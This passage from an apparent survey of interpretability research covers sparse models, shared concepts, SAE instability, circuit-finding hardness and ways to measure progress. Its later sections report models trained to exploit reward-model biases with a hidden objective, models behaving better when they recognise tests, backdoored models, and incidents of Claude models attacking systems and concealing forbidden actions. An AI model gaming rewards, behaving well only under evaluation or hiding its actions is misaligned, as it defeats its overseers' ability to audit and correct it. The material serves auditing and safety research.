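Here $K$ is the number of neurons active per token in each layer, and $M$ is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the width of the residual stream. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider offsets this. Going from no limit to eight active neurons required more widening. The main sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model that matched it.

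Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, in both training and use. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and can't easily skip zeros scattered through a block. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as everything else. Gao and colleagues think better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but that they are unlikely ever to match ordinary models in efficiency.

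A developer competing to offer the most capable model would not pay this price. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost at least $10 billion. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought it would be "a tough sell" to persuade companies to spend even millions more for the same performance, however dramatic the gains in interpretability. Making layers a few times wider is more plausible, since mixture-of-experts models already have many more neurons than they use on each token. But the evidence for this approach comes from a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and a developer would want to see it tested on a larger one.

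### Using a readable model to explain an ordinary one

Leo Gao says that having to train special models is a downside, but that the team accepts it because these models' circuits are so clean. One hope is that ordinary models contain similar circuits. The bracket failure offers some support for this, though an ordinary model could fail on long lists for another reason.

The team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before each attention and MLP part. Training encouraged both models to keep predicting well when they received translated activations. The team then shifted the sparse model's signal for a double quote towards a single quote and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit meant to make the ordinary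 model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect.

These preliminary results show that a readable model can help locate and change a feature in an ordinary one, but not that both models compute the feature in the same way. The bridges make the models agree at certain points, but the models could use different methods between those points, just as a network can compute $x^2-1$ in two ways.

Sparse models can also help researchers test their tools, because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of their sparse model and checked how well each recovered the neurons' output directions. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Neither came close to a perfect match, even though the researchers gave both tools the correct number of neurons and the correct number active at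 a time.

It is much less clear how to extend these results from quotes and brackets to the behaviour that matters most for safety. Commenting on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a forum post announcing the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and accept that some may have no simple description. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as texts involving deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a frontier model does.

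### When a network only looks legible

Training lowers the loss in whatever way the network's design allows. With SoLU, it probably did so by using weak activations, which the researchers' test ignored. This does not require the network to have any tendency to deceive.

Strict limits close some of these routes. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so no later step can enlarge it, and in a weight-sparse model a missing connection can't carry anything. Other routes remain, because the strength of a signal can also carry information. Gao and colleagues tried to reduce every node in their circuits to two possible values, but this worked for only some tasks. Their bracket circuit, for example, represents nesting depth by the strength of one signal, so labeling that signal "inside a list" would leave out the depth.

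Rewarding a network directly for a high readability score would be riskier. SAE features from networks with random weights can score well on automated tests, and training could produce neurons that are easy to describe while the important computation happens elsewhere. Developers who use such a score to choose between designs also need a test they didn't use in making the choice, such as predicting where the complete model will fail.

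## Whether understanding depends on method, effort or luck

Researchers have explained a network that adds numbers on a clock, but not ARC's 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The difference may be luck, if some networks happen to work in ways people can follow and others don't. Researchers may also have used the wrong methods, or not yet done enough work. All three explanations could be partly true, but they call for different responses, because more work won't help much with the wrong methods, and even better methods won't help if a network has no description that people could follow.

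### Whether networks share people's concepts

Training rewards a language model for good predictions, whether or not it uses human concepts. If the model's concepts match ours, a label such as "Texas" can describe one of its features, but if they don't, even a perfect tool would return patterns that nobody has a name for. Researchers cannot choose whether the concepts match once the network is trained.

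Several hypotheses imply that a match would not be accidental. One is universality, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features or algorithms. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks use the same algorithms but may represent them differently, from a strong version, in which the representations also converge. They find support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, but less support for the strong one. If only the weak version is true, even a complete explanation of one model may not apply to another.

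The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect neural networks to learn human concepts in particular. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston. According to the hypothesis, human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and any system that learns to predict the world efficiently will find the same ones.

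Philosophers discuss a related idea, natural kinds, which are categories that exist independently of human goals. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the chemical elements as an example, but stresses that human concepts change as people's goals do. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts that we no longer understand. Learning even concepts that depend on human goals helps a language model predict its training text, because people with those goals wrote it. Such concepts are less useful to a model that learns to solve problems by trial and error, and the concepts most useful to that model may not appear in any text.

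### Evidence for and against a shared representation

The best-known version of strong universality is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

Researchers can test this by giving a vision model 1,000 pictures and a language model their captions. For each item, they list the ten other items with the most similar activations in each model and count how many are on both lists. If the two lists for a beach scene share four items, its score is 0.4. Unrelated lists would score about 0.01 on average.

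*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites Huh and colleagues' finding that language models become more similar to vision models as they get better at predicting text. It also describes image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Convergence of this kind does not make a network readable, because rotating all of its activations would scramble the individual numbers but leave every item's neighbours the same. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that more capable models agree more on how items relate to each other, including across the whole dataset, but that this trend weakens as the comparison requires closer agreement on distances.

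Some of the apparent agreement may also be an artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues raise a technical objection to the hypothesis. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their objection is that part of the alignment may reflect a growing number of chance correlations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that correlations can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, if a feature is active for dogs and for foxes at dusk, it could mean "dog" and sometimes activate in error, or it could mean "dog or fox at dusk". Records of when the feature is active fit both readings.

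*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained ones scored 0.864. A high score is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same concepts. The trained models' lower score doesn't show that they learned different concepts, since training could remove some of the similarity due to a shared architecture while adding similarity due to shared concepts.

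The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas all detect edges but whose planning systems differ widely between species. If the pattern is general, researchers will find it easier to read what a model has detected in its input than how it selects its actions, though the second matters more for safety.

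However, people may not need to start out with a network's concepts if they can learn them. Schools don't teach addition by rotating angles, but Nanda and colleagues could understand a network that added this way because they knew the mathematics. Developers also have some influence over how understandable networks are, since they have trained small ones to be easier to read. Luck would be the main obstacle only if networks relied on concepts too complicated for people to learn and no practical change in training could prevent it.

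### The argument that researchers used the wrong unit

In a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Lucius Bushnaq argued that interpretability was going badly because researchers were studying the wrong things. He compared them to engineers who have a record of every transistor in a laptop and ask whether a particular transistor is the one for the web browser. The engineers should first translate the transistor states into program code, which has parts they can study separately. He thought neurons were likewise probably the wrong unit, and that a mathematical translation into better units should exist.

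Bushnaq reasoned from the fact that neural networks work on data they haven't seen. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, fitted to internet text, would fail on new text because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 has as many parameters and copes well with new text, so he concluded that the algorithm it runs must have a shorter description than its weights.

A network can have more parameters than its behaviour requires, because many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model computes $y = abx$ and the data follow $y = 6x$. Every pair with $ab = 6$ fits perfectly, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, so the model is only as complex as one with a single parameter. Bushnaq cited singular learning theory, which measures a trained network's complexity by how freely its parameters can vary without changing its behaviour.

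Segerie objected that some knowledge may have no short description. Good chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and a chess program may do the same. He also pointed out that the explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between "John" and "Mary" was already very long and still incomplete. Bushnaq replied that researchers could treat memorised facts like files on a hard disk and concentrate on the algorithm that decides when to look them up.

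That reply is reasonable, but a description can be shorter than the weights and still be too long. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a description 1,000 times shorter would still contain 175 million numbers. Reading them at one per second would take more than five years.

Neurons have turned out to be more readable than Bushnaq expected, which counts against his example but supports his broader point about method. Arora and colleagues made their circuits about 100 times smaller by measuring activations at a different place in the same model. The model had not changed, so luck could not explain the improvement. However, some good tools keep giving conflicting accounts of the same network, which weakens the case for method.

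### Features that change with the random seed

If an SAE found the units a network really uses, a second one trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only their random initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

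Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs trained on a much smaller model shared 42%. Among nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but using more features per SAE reduced it.

Features that appeared in only one SAE could still be easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10. So a clear label does not prove that a feature is one of the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, among other possible ways.

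Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, although they used a smaller dictionary and a looser rule for matching features. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

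Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to superficial details, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. Suppose that region has three dimensions. One SAE might divide it along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might cover the same region with different directions, including (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the first three and so matches none of them.

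Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs, used the most stable ones to start new SAEs, and lost almost no accuracy. This suggests better methods can reduce the problem. But their main experiments used a small model from 2019. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, so the remedy may not work as well for the largest models.

### Several groups of neurons for one answer

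Neurons don't depend on the seed of a second network, but researchers still have to choose which ones to include in an explanation. Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". To answer it, a model has to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) then asked how many neurons such a result needs, using similar two-step questions and three smaller models.

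For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 26 of 32 cases, the model's answer then began with that step, such as "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Yavuz judged these subsets by the model's scores for the two answers and did not check what text the model would write.

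A simpler possibility than two separate mechanisms is that the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1, and the preference starts at 3.5. Any four neurons will reverse it, so there are many groups that don't overlap. If the preference starts at 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Yavuz did find that the neurons' effects roughly added up, and that separate groups were more common when the model was less confident. It would be misleading to say that four particular neurons produce the answer, but all 12 could still contribute to it.

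Another of Yavuz's experiments exposed a flaw in a common test. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. Without this second control, the first result would have looked like evidence that the neurons help the model recall the capital, so the experiment is a point in favour of method.

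### What the hardness of finding circuits implies

Yavuz could test every subset because there were only 12 neurons. Each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets, so 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a clever algorithm could avoid such a search.

"The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability" proves that, for many kinds of circuit, no algorithm can find the circuit quickly in every case, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science. For example, it is NP-hard to find a circuit below a given size that produces the network's output for one input by itself. This means that, if the conjecture is right, the time needed in the worst cases grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Finding a circuit that works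 for all inputs is even harder. These problems remain hard when the network has only a few layers, or when the circuit only has to be guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

These proofs rule out a tool that quickly finds the smallest circuit in any network it is given. They apply to AI agents as much as to people. But they concern worst cases, and trained networks may not be among them. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-hard problems because real instances often have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate the single-input version of the circuit problem into a well-studied logic problem that has good practical software.

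Researchers can also settle for a circuit that may include many unnecessary neurons. They can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The resulting circuit still produces the original output, and they know it needs that neuron. This takes at most one test per neuron. The circuit could still be useful for predicting or changing the output.

A circuit found by such a shortcut may work only on the inputs that researchers tested. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why some circuits look faithful at first and then fail elsewhere. They also say the available evidence suggests that trained networks don't have an especially convenient structure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that the circuit an approximate search returns can also depend heavily on how researchers measure performance and where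 they set the threshold.

### What it would cost to understand larger networks

If existing methods are good enough, understanding may mainly be a matter of work. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, told Filan in 2020 that mechanistic transparency could take too much work to be practical. In the best case, a network would consist of separate modules, and the work of understanding it would grow in proportion to its size. Shah thought the work was more likely to grow faster than that, because people would struggle to find the modules even if they existed. Checking a model would then take a growing share of the work of developing it.

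Filan replied that the computation needed for training also grows faster than a network's size. From early measurements of how prediction errors fall with more computation and more parameters, he estimated that it grows roughly as $N^{1.6}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Shah found this reasonable. The table shows what this estimate implies for a network 100 times larger, if training and understanding the original network each took one unit of resources.

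| Cost | Original network | 100 times more parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, growing as $N^{1.6}$ | 1 | about 1,600 |
| Understanding, growing as $N$ | 1 | 100 |
| Understanding, growing as $N^2$ | 1 | 10,000 |

Understanding the larger network would cost about 6% as much as training it if growth is linear, and about six times as much if growth is quadratic.

The initial cost of understanding a network matters at least as much as how fast that cost grows with network size. Shah estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years on one image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train the network. Starting from that ratio, if the cost of understanding grew linearly with size, it would still be about 3,000 times the training cost for a network 100 times larger.

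Filan expected later work to take much less effort, because researchers had learned from the first project what to look for. He was also studying how to make networks more modular. He said that no single person would have to understand every part. Shah worried that systems more capable than people would use concepts we don't have. Filan agreed that this would make the work harder, but said that people who had learned a new concept from one system could use it to understand others.

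How fast the work of explaining a network grows with its size depends largely on how much its parts interact. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 200 parts form 19,900, so if every pair needed its own explanation, doubling the network would roughly quadruple the work. In Yavuz's two-step questions, only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. This result favours Filan's view, but it covers small groups of neurons on short factual questions, and the measurements could have missed weaker interactions.

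### Letting AI systems do the work

AI systems can do much of this work. In 2024, the research lab Transluce used language models to describe all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and published the descriptions.

Paulo and Belrose tested automatic descriptions of SAE features on 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. More recent systems use agents that also run experiments, as Goodfire's agents did when describing neurons.

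GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature in Gerasimov and colleagues' study was stable or unstable just by reading the feature's explanation, because unstable features more often had explanations about word fragments or capital letters.

Descriptions are useful only if they help someone predict or change what a model does. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only transcripts of the model's behaviour. Another 2026 study found that systems could pass standard tests of verbal readouts without access to the model's internal states. These results are the best evidence so far against relying on effort alone, since thousands of agents using an uninformative tool would still learn little.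 But both results concern particular tools, and agents might do better with others.

When interpretability work is automated, another AI model usually checks it and may fail to catch its errors, especially if both models had similar training. Researchers can also test the work without relying on a model's judgment. They can write down what an intervention should do before they try it, or run the whole process on a network with random weights to see whether it still produces confident explanations.

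People can also check a random sample of the descriptions. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would still allow more than 4,000 wrong descriptions. This might be acceptable for a reference work, but not for a search for one dangerous mechanism.

### Replies to sceptics and the case for a theory

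Some people doubt that any combination of method and effort will be enough. They think the best networks are bound to be uninterpretable, or that faithful explanations become too complicated for people to use as networks grow. Potts replies that biologists aren't discouraged by the difficulty of their subject, and that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. These properties are a better reason to expect easy experiments than simple explanations, because people did not design the algorithms that networks learn.

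Other sceptics say that interpretability has contributed nothing to progress in AI. Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better alternatives to the transformer, and that studying how transformers represent the position of each word helped developers build models that can handle much longer texts. He compares saying that engineers don't need theories to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics.

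Potts concedes more to sceptics about safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internal workings helped to find or fix the cause. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term. Anthropic later used verbal readouts to help find faulty training examples, which is a modest success of the kind he was looking for.

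Simon and colleagues make a different case for optimism. They predict that a scientific theory of how networks learn will emerge, which they call learning mechanics, and say that the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Their evidence includes simple laws that hold for very complicated networks. The best known are scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls predictably as computation, data and parameters increase.

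Another law concerns the step size $\eta$ that training uses. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step changes the distance $x$ from the minimum to

$$x' = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 15, each step lands on the other side of the minimum, half as far away. If $\lambda$ is 25, each step lands 1.5 times as far away, so training should become unstable once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. In experiments on three architectures that computed every step from the full dataset, the curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed near it. Researchers can now largely explain why it stops there, but not yet why it rises.

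These laws suggest that trained networks are regular enough to study scientifically. But they describe averages and totals, not what a particular model has learned. For example, knowing the curvature of a model's loss would not reveal whether the model represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. A theory could help interpretability more directly if it predicted which data and architectures lead to separate, readable mechanisms, because developers would then depend less on luck.

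### Observations that would separate the answers

Suppose several teams try to predict how a network will behave on untested kinds of input. Their score is how much better they do than a team that has seen only the network's past behaviour. If a new tool greatly improves the score on the same network with the same amount of work, the old method was the problem. If the score keeps rising with the same tool as the teams put in 10 and then 100 times as many hours, the problem was too little effort.

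To measure luck, the teams would use the same tool for the same number of hours on several equally capable networks. Large differences in how well they understood networks that differ only in their random seed would be due to luck. Large differences between architectures or training sets would be better news, because developers can choose those.

A score that stops rising at a low level would be harder to interpret, since the tool might be inadequate or the network might be too hard to understand. The teams could then test the tool on a network of similar size with a known mechanism built in. If it missed that mechanism, that would suggest the tool was the problem. If agents spent thousands of hours on ARC's 432-parameter network without success, it would be hard to believe that more work alone would be enough to understand a language model.

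The argument about unfamiliar concepts needs to be tested on people. Researchers could take a feature that a network uses reliably but that has no name, show volunteers many examples of it, and test whether they can recognise new examples and predict what happens when someone changes the feature. Success would show that people can learn concepts from networks. If even experts failed after long practice on most of the features that matter for a decision, that would be the clearest sign yet of bad luck.

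## How progress in interpretability is measured

Scoring a forecast that researchers will understand half of a language model by 2030 requires a measure of understanding. One option is to measure what researchers know, by how many of the model's parts have a description, how accurately the descriptions predict activations, or how much worse the model predicts text when an explanation replaces the real computation. Another is to test whether the knowledge is useful, for example in finding a goal that someone has hidden in the model.

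### Descriptions and their accuracy

The simplest measure is component coverage, the share of a model's parts that have a description. Coverage of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% in 2024, when Transluce published descriptions of all of them. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the descriptions scored about as well on automated tests as a human expert's.

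A vague description raises coverage as much as a precise one, and this count excludes the attention heads and the connections between neurons. It has also reached its maximum, so it can't measure further progress on this model.

Accuracy is more informative, but it depends on choices that differ between studies. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles in one model have one main job. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, he found that about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. The second figure is higher partly because it includes poles with two related jobs.

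*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) says that older neuron readings had no stated threshold and did not carry over from one study to the next. It proposes treating a reading as a measurement, with a stated unit and resolution, a defined set of inputs and a rule for when the reading is valid. Researchers could then repeat the measurement on a later version of a model and compare the results, which a forecast would require.

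### Loss as lost training compute

A third measure replaces part of the model's computation with an explanation, such as an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and records how much the loss rises. Researchers often convert the result into a percentage:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is the loss with the explanation in place, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when researchers destroy the activations, often by setting them to zero.

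Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 3 with the explanation substituted in, and 13 under ablation. The explanation recovers 10 of the 11 points that ablation adds, or 91%. But a loss of 13 is worse than guessing at random from 50,000 tokens, which gives about 10.8, so almost anything looks good by comparison. Replacing the whole model with GPT-2 small would still score 88% if GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.3 on the same text.

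Lucius Bushnaq argues for a logarithmic scale, which converts the added loss into lost training compute. The first reductions in loss are cheap, because a model gets them from learning which words are common. Later ones cost far more. Suppose the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute, which is close to what early studies of scaling found. The model with the explanation in place then predicts text as well as an ordinary model trained with the fraction

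$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{replaced}}}\right)^{20}$$

of the original compute. For losses of 2 and 3, this is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%.

| Loss with the explanation in place | Percent recovered | Equivalent training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.00 | 90.9% | 0.03% |
| 2.20 | 98.2% | 15% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 82% |

The last few percentage points on the linear scale cover nearly all the difference between a very poor model and the original. In 2024, OpenAI researchers inserted an SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, which raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. In the example above, a 90% reduction in training compute would still give a "recovered" score of about 98%.

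Explained variance can also overstate how much of a model's performance an SAE preserves. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports SAEs that explain 93% of the variance at layers 7 and 11. Inserting them raised the loss from 3.3 to 3.45 and 3.57, respectively. By the formula above, these losses correspond to about 41% and 21% of the original training compute, a twofold difference between SAEs with the same explained variance.

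The 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured after removing weak neuron activations also looks larger after this conversion. It is equivalent to losing about 44% of the training compute with the same exponent, or about 25% with an exponent of 0.1. Because the estimate depends on the exponent, researchers need to measure how loss falls with compute for the model they are studying. This requires training smaller versions, which is expensive, or finding some that already exist.

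Lost compute is still a better measure than percent recovered, but it doesn't measure understanding by itself. An exact copy of a network would lose no compute and explain nothing. An SAE with millions of features that nobody has examined would also score well if its reconstructions were accurate. The strictest test would replace the computation with the written descriptions alone. Tigges and colleagues came close to this by simulating single neurons, but the 73% they recovered is again a linear percentage. Errors that are harmless in one neuron could also add up if descriptions replaced thousands at once.

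### How "90%" and "less than 0.01%" can both be true

Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. He was responding to Cammarata's essay, and according to *Media Monitor*, he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The two figures measure different things, although they seem to contradict each other.

Cammarata's 90% describes the network, whereas Hilton's figure describes what people know about how the whole system works. A neuron pole can have one main job even if nobody knows what that job is.

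Even if every neuron had a description and most of the descriptions were correct, most of a model's behaviour could remain unexplained. Suppose that explaining an answer requires correct descriptions of 100 neurons, and that each description has an independent 90% chance of being correct. All 100 would be correct for only $0.9^{100}$ of answers, or about 0.003%. Hilton didn't necessarily reason this way, and an explanation with a few mistakes could still be useful.

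Descriptions of a model's neurons can also be compared with its weights by the amount of information each contains. If each of Llama 3.1 8B's 459,000 neurons had a 25-word description, at roughly 10 bits per word, the descriptions would contain about 115 million bits. That is 0.09% of the about 128 billion bits the weights take up at the usual 16 bits each. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many different settings of the weights would produce the same behaviour.

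Hilton's estimate is useful for correcting the idea that a model is transparent if its neurons are readable. But it can't be the basis for a forecast, because there is no agreed way to tell whether the figure has risen from 0.01% to 0.02%.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

Researchers can measure progress on practical tasks with known answers, which avoids having to define a percentage of understanding. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress with empirical feedback. The team found that SAEs were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful prompts, which shows why such tests need a strong baseline.

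Earlier that year, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators had tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training.

The researchers trained Claude on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. Claude also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

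Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective:

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | SAE features | Yes, quickly |
| One | Training data and unrestricted sampling, but no SAE features | Yes |
| One | Ordinary access through an API | No |

The team without SAE features succeeded by writing the start of Claude's reply as if it were a private note about what not to mention, then letting Claude continue.

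Both teams with SAEs succeeded, as did one of the two without them, but four teams are too few to show that SAEs made the difference. Even if SAEs had no effect, there would be a 50% chance that the one team to fail was a team without them. That team also lacked the training data. In a later comparison of eight techniques by people who already knew the objective, analysing the training data and examining SAE features worked best.

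The game shows that interpretability tools can contribute to a successful audit. The game was probably easier than a real audit, because the training documents described the biases openly. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such obvious evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a misaligned model from start to finish. Using agents makes it practical to repeat an investigation many times. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is stronger evidence for internal readings than the four-team game, because the agents could not find the answer in the training data. The test still involved a fault that researchers had introduced on purpose.

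### Internal readings in model assessments

Developers now use interpretability to assess models before release. One concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would get misleadingly good results.

In its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal representations associated with evaluation awareness and suppressed them while the model took safety tests. In some cases, the model showed more misaligned behaviour than it did without the intervention, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests.

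A strong intervention can also make a model behave worse just by disrupting it, so researchers need a second baseline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests normally, 6% when researchers suppress evaluation awareness, and 3% when they suppress unrelated directions equally strongly. Only three of the five added percentage points would then be specific to evaluation awareness.

During the 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used verbal readouts to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Someone reading only the model's text would have missed these cases. Because verbal readouts can contain false statements, the researchers checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

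By December 2026, this kind of work had become central to Anthropic's interpretability research. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks, but now gives more attention to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has helped investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

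One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

If researchers measure progress by comparing an internal tool with a monitor that reads the model's text, the tool's advantage could grow from year to year just because the text has become less useful. They should therefore report the tool's own success rate as well as its advantage over the monitor.

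Real investigations are also hard to score because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Developers could count how often a reading of a model's internals pointed to a cause they later confirmed in another way, such as by finding faulty training data. They would also have to count the false leads, because published successes show that the tools can help but not how often they do.

### Neurons against trained classifiers and steering methods

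*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) tested whether readable neurons are useful for safety work. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in an open model based on the neurons' descriptions, the texts that activated them most and the words they made more likely. This selection required no labelled examples or further training.

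The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. A developer with good labels is therefore probably better off training a classifier for detection. Neurons could be more useful against a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of.

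Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in models before and after further training. Some of the models had backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had been trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, which made them behave badly more widely. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

Another experiment shows what internal measures can add to ordinary tests. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks, and judge success by whether the model then does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been through this process and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, sometimes through a mechanism similar to a backdoor. Accuracy tests alone would have missed this difference, which matters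 because someone might later recover the hidden knowledge.

### The five dimensions of the 2026 survey

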